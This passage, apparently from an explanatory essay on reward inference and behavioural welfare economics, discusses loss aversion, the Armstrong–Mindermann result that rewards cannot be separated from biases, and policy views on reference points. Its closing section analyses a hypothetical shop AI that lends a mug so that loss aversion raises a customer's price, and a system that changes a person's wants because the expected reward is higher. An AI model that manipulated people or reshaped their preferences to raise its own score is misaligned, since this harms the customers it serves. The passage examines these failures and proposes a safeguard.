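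If 200 participants each play eight rounds, one for every combination, the study yields 1,600 choices, with 800 on each side of every comparison. Each round should use a new pair of similar tickets, and the experimenter should rotate the pairs so that no pair always goes with the same combination. She should also play out each round immediately. If she instead paid for one randomly chosen round, participants would expect a mixture of all eight, which would weaken the differences in expectation. Earlier experiments suggest also demonstrating the random draw several times and measuring each person's λ with similar tickets beforehand.

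### Four checks on the fitted reward

The engineer should start by predicting choices in a context left out of the training data. With the lottery tickets, she can fit the reward to seven of the eight combinations, predict choices in the eighth, and repeat this for each combination. Setting aside choices at random is a much weaker test, because every combination then also appears in the training data. The reward fails if it predicts well in familiar combinations but no better than a fixed score per option in the new one. Its accuracy is also limited because people don't always choose the same way. If someone picks her favourite 80% of the time, no reward can predict her choices more often than that, and she gives the same answer to a repeated question 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A repeat rate of 68% therefore suggests a maximum accuracy of about 80%.

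Next, she adds a decoy, an option that hardly anyone wants, and compares the predicted change in the odds between the original options with the actual change. A reward with one score per option fails if people respond to the decoy, because it doesn't take the menu as an input. A flexible reward that includes the menu but not the format can wrongly predict an attraction effect for televisions shown in photographs because it learned from tables of numbers.

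In the third check, she changes the reference point while keeping the menu and outcomes the same, first by changing what people own and then by changing what they expect. The reward fails if its predictions don't change when people's choices do, or if its predictions depend on ownership when people's choices depend on expectations. She has to check each person separately, because in Campos-Mercade and colleagues' exchange study, a reward that predicted no response to expectations would have been right about the average but wrong about both the loss-averse and the gain-seeking participants.

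Finally, she repeats some choices within the session and again after, say, four weeks. If people give the same answers as before 80% of the time within the session and 79% after four weeks, their choices are noisy but stable. If agreement drops to 60% after four weeks, either their tastes have changed or something else has changed that the description of the context omits.

Failing the last check may also mean that people are still learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone whose average shortfall from the best option shrinks towards zero, and assumes nothing else about how she learns. It proves that an observer can identify her best option but cannot in general recover the rest of her reward. A viewer who tries several genres and settles on thrillers reveals her favourite, but her later choices give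 little evidence of how she would compare comedies with documentaries. If her choices instead follow a logit formula whose scores approach her true reward, the observer can recover that reward from how often she picks each option.

### Separating taste from mistake

A reward can pass all four checks without showing which of a person's choices reflect what she wants. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) points out that a method that wrongly assumes people have unlimited attention may still find a reward that reproduces their behaviour. In its driving task, the method could fit a reward that includes a bonus for crossing patches of ice, so a driver who overlooks ice would appear to like driving on it.

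Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They split a person's behaviour into a reward and a planner, a rule that turns rewards into behaviour and contains all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour.

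Suppose a woman refuses to sell her mug for $4. Here are three ways to split her behaviour:

- The mug is worth $3 to her, and she mistakenly gives losses too much weight.
- The mug is worth $4.50 to her because she owns it, and she makes no mistake.
- She wants to be rid of the mug, and always does the opposite of what she wants.

Once the details are filled in, all three give the same predictions in every context, so they pass or fail the checks together. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* adds that evidence can never change the relative probability of such explanations.

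Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the third one, absurd as it seems, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner seek the lowest reward instead of the highest adds almost nothing to the program's length. An even less informative explanation gives the person a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. This is about as short as any explanation can be, because every explanation has to reproduce her behaviour.

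A sensible explanation also has to specify where she goes wrong and by how much, for instance why an irrelevant number affects her price for chocolate more than her price for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that such an explanation is probably longer than the empty ones. They argue for this conclusion without proving it, but the result about reversed signs does not depend on it.

People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people share assumptions about what counts as reasonable that they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. An engineer has to specify some of these assumptions explicitly.

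Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can help identify what they want. In one example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. Either she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she wants to flatter him by losing and has inferred from his confidence that his hand is better. These two rewards are exact opposites. Finding out whether her decision relied on the cards or on Bob's confidence would tell them apart, which supports Dietrich and List's case for admitting psychological evidence. But this still requires working out what the processes in Alice's head represent.

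### When a model of the bias helps

A bias that an engineer has accounted for can make a person's reward easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and tried to infer their rewards. In one task, a driver with one of four possible rewards merged into traffic. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the method typically gave the true reward a probability of 25%, no better than a guess. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and this difference in behaviour raised the typical probability to 50%.

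This benefit requires knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues assumed, as is usual, that biased people were rational apart from random noise, the rewards they inferred could be worse than if they had ignored the behaviour altogether. Assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength was often enough to beat the usual assumption. In their randomly generated environments, every bias they tried except the one based on prospect theory, which includes loss aversion, made behaviour more informative at some strength. Modelling loss aversion may therefore prevent errors without adding information.

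*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more reassuring about small errors. It proves that if some reward close to the true one explains a demonstrator's behaviour, the learned reward transfers about as well as the demonstrator's own. Misjudging how randomly the demonstrator acts amounts to rescaling her reward. The result doesn't cover the mug owner, because no single value for the mug explains both her selling price and what she would pay as a buyer. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) warns that a model of the wrong form can bias the estimated reward and invalidate predictions about a changed environment. An engineer who doubts her model of the bias can fit several models and act only where their recommendations agree.

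### Which context effects to serve

Economists faced the same problem before engineers did. They want to avoid paternalism by deferring to people's own preferences, but people who choose differently in different contexts may have no single set of preferences to defer to (Thoma 2020). *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces much of the disagreement to a choice between the principle that the preferences that matter for welfare do not depend on context and the principle that the consumer is sovereign.

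**Keep consumption utility only.** On this view, gain–loss utility is a bias to remove. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a proposal by Han Bleichrodt and colleagues for a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The physician fits prospect theory to the patient's earlier survey answers, sets λ to 1, leaves all probabilities unweighted, and uses the remaining utility function to choose the treatment.

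The main objection is that the choices do not show which valuation is mistaken. In one of the mug experiments, the median seller asked for $7.12 and the median chooser valued the mug at $3.12. Infante and colleagues point out that these figures do not show whether the seller's is too high or the chooser's too low. A defender can answer that the feeling of loss usually fades while the mug stays useful, so the chooser's figure, which excludes that feeling, is a better guide to how the person's life will go. That is plausible for mugs, but choices alone cannot confirm it because it is a claim about feelings over time.

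**One option is to count gain–loss feelings as real.** If losing the mug hurts, a system meant to serve the mug's owner should take the hurt into account. But such a system can raise its score by lowering expectations instead of improving outcomes, as with the surprise mugs in the previous section. Kőszegi and Rabin's 2009 model partly addresses this problem by treating bad news about the future as a loss, so a system that lowered someone's hopes would have to count the disappointment. The model does not address the case of a person whom the system kept from hoping in the first place.

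Sometimes these two views recommend the same policy. Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, analyse policies that move the reference point. If gain–loss feelings are real, a small move affects welfare mainly by changing what people compare their outcome with. Any change in their behaviour has a negligible effect, because they were already choosing what was best for them. If the feelings are a bias, only the change in behaviour matters. With loss aversion over a single good, a lower reference point is better on either view, because it reduces felt losses and stops people from giving up too much to avoid them.

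Reck and Seibold apply this to German pensions, where many people retire exactly at the official "normal" age. Raising that age lowers the amount of leisure people treat as normal. On the real-feelings view, they then feel better about the leisure they have, and on the bias view, they stop retiring too early. Taken literally, the simple model implies that the normal age should be as high as possible. But if people also feel losses in a second good, such as income, raising the age can eventually do more harm than good. Under modest conditions, which exclude diminishing sensitivity, the two views still agree on whether a small increase helps or harms. In the published version, Reck and Seibold (2026) claim a benefit only for local increases.

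**One option is to follow only choices that agree across contexts.** Bernheim and Rangel would rank one option above another only if the person's choices between them do not change with conditions that the planner considers irrelevant. For the median prices above, this criterion ranks a mug above $3 and below $8 but does not rank it against $5, so it gives no answer in exactly the cases that caused the problem. Bernheim and Rangel suggest discarding choices made when something impaired the person's attention or reasoning, but the planner must then decide again what counts as a mistake. Leaving some options unranked can still be useful to a system with other courses of action, such as asking the person or leaving things as they are.

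**There may be no inner true preference to find.** Infante and colleagues think the other approaches often rely on the picture of a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, whose preferences would emerge if the shell were removed. They test this idea with Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe but has perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows everything about the health benefits of fruit and the pleasures of cake, but this may not settle which is better for him. If it doesn't, he makes no error of reasoning by following his inclination towards whatever is in front, so his choices can depend on the display too, and better reasoning would not reveal a hidden ranking in Joe.

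They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more for identical electricity because the tariff is confusing. But they think the choices about the mug and the cake are different, because there is no objective ranking for the person to have missed.

One reply is that the purified preference need not belong to an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the approach with structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she reasons. This avoids the implausible psychology of an inner agent, but it doesn't obviously answer the SuperReasoner example, because a person's attitudes can fit together whether she ranks cake or fruit first.

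Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler raise a more practical objection, that the cafeteria has to put something in front. A system that controls the display likewise needs some basis for arranging it, even if Joe has no hidden ranking. Infante and colleagues' argument provides no formula for this. A defender of their argument could reply that the system should make both dishes easy to find and compare, and let Joe choose.

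### Lending the mug

Suppose a shop's AI system earns a reward whenever a customer buys something she would rather keep than give back. It lends a customer a mug for a week and then offers to sell it to her for $2.50. As in the earlier examples, the mug is worth 3 to her and each dollar 1, with η at 1 and λ at 2. Before the loan, she would pay at most $2. By the end of the week, she thinks of the mug as hers, so giving it back would be a loss. Keeping it at price p is worth 3 − 3p and returning it is worth −6, so she would now pay up to $3.

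| | Consumption utility | Gain–loss utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She never borrows the mug and does not buy it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She borrows it and buys it for $2.50 | 0.50 | −5 | −4.50 |
| She borrows it and returns it | 0 | −6 | −6 |

The system compares the last two rows and records a success because buying is 1.50 better than returning. Whether it has served her preference depends on which of the four answers is right.

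If only consumption utility counts, the system has satisfied her preference. She paid $2.50 for a mug worth $3, a purchase that her dislike of parting with money would otherwise have prevented. In this model the loan can't make her overpay, because the loss of the mug exactly offsets the loss of the money. But this conclusion depends on her treating the payment as a loss. If λ is 1 for money and 2 for mugs, the loan raises her highest price from $3 to $4.50. The system could then charge her $4 for a mug worth $3, which would not satisfy her preference.

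If gain–loss feelings are real, the loan has harmed her in both versions. At $2.50 she pays to avoid a loss that the system created, and ends up 4.50 worse off than if it had left her alone. Adding a gain of 3 for the moment the mug arrived still leaves her 1.50 worse off, apart from any pleasure she got from using it that week. The two views of the loan therefore conflict at $2.50. Reck and Seibold's result does not rule this out, because it concerns small moves of the reference point, and a whole mug is a large move.

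She refuses the mug at $2.50 without the loan and buys it with the loan, so by Bernheim and Rangel's criterion her choices do not show whether buying it is better for her. The system cannot count the sale as a benefit, and nobody can count it as a harm. Discarding the second choice because the seller arranged the conditions to change it would rest on a judgement about sellers, not on her choices.

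According to Infante and colleagues, there may be no true price for the system to find or miss. One can still ask whether the customer knew what the loan was for and, if not, whether she would have accepted it had she known.

Armstrong and Mindermann offer a definition that seems to fit such cases. A system overrides a person's reward when it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour serves that reward badly. Applying this to the mug requires first choosing one of the four answers. If her reward is consumption utility, the $2.50 sale does not override it. The definition also has no neutral starting point, so failing to correct someone's mistakes counts against a system too. Measured by consumption utility alone, a system that does not lend her the mug leaves her 50 cents worse off than she could have been.

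They also show why uncertainty about her reward is not enough to restrain the system. Suppose leaving her alone is worth 10 by her ordinary reward. Changing what she wants is worth only 9 by that reward, but it gives her new wants that the system can satisfy to a value of 100. If the system assigns a 2% probability to the new wants being the ones that count, the expected value of changing her is 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 9 = 10.82. This is more than 10, so the system changes her.

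One safeguard is to judge each action from the reference point the person had before the system did anything. From that reference point, buying the mug at $2.50 is worth 6 − 7.50 = −1.50, so the system gains nothing by lending it in order to sell it. This safeguard has a drawback, because some loans teach people what they like. A customer who discovers that the mug keeps her coffee hot has a good reason to pay more. To find out whether she learned something about the mug or was only avoiding a loss, the shop could take it back, wait a month and ask what she would pay. Her price should still be above $2 if she learned something, but should have fallen back to about $2 if she was only avoiding a loss.
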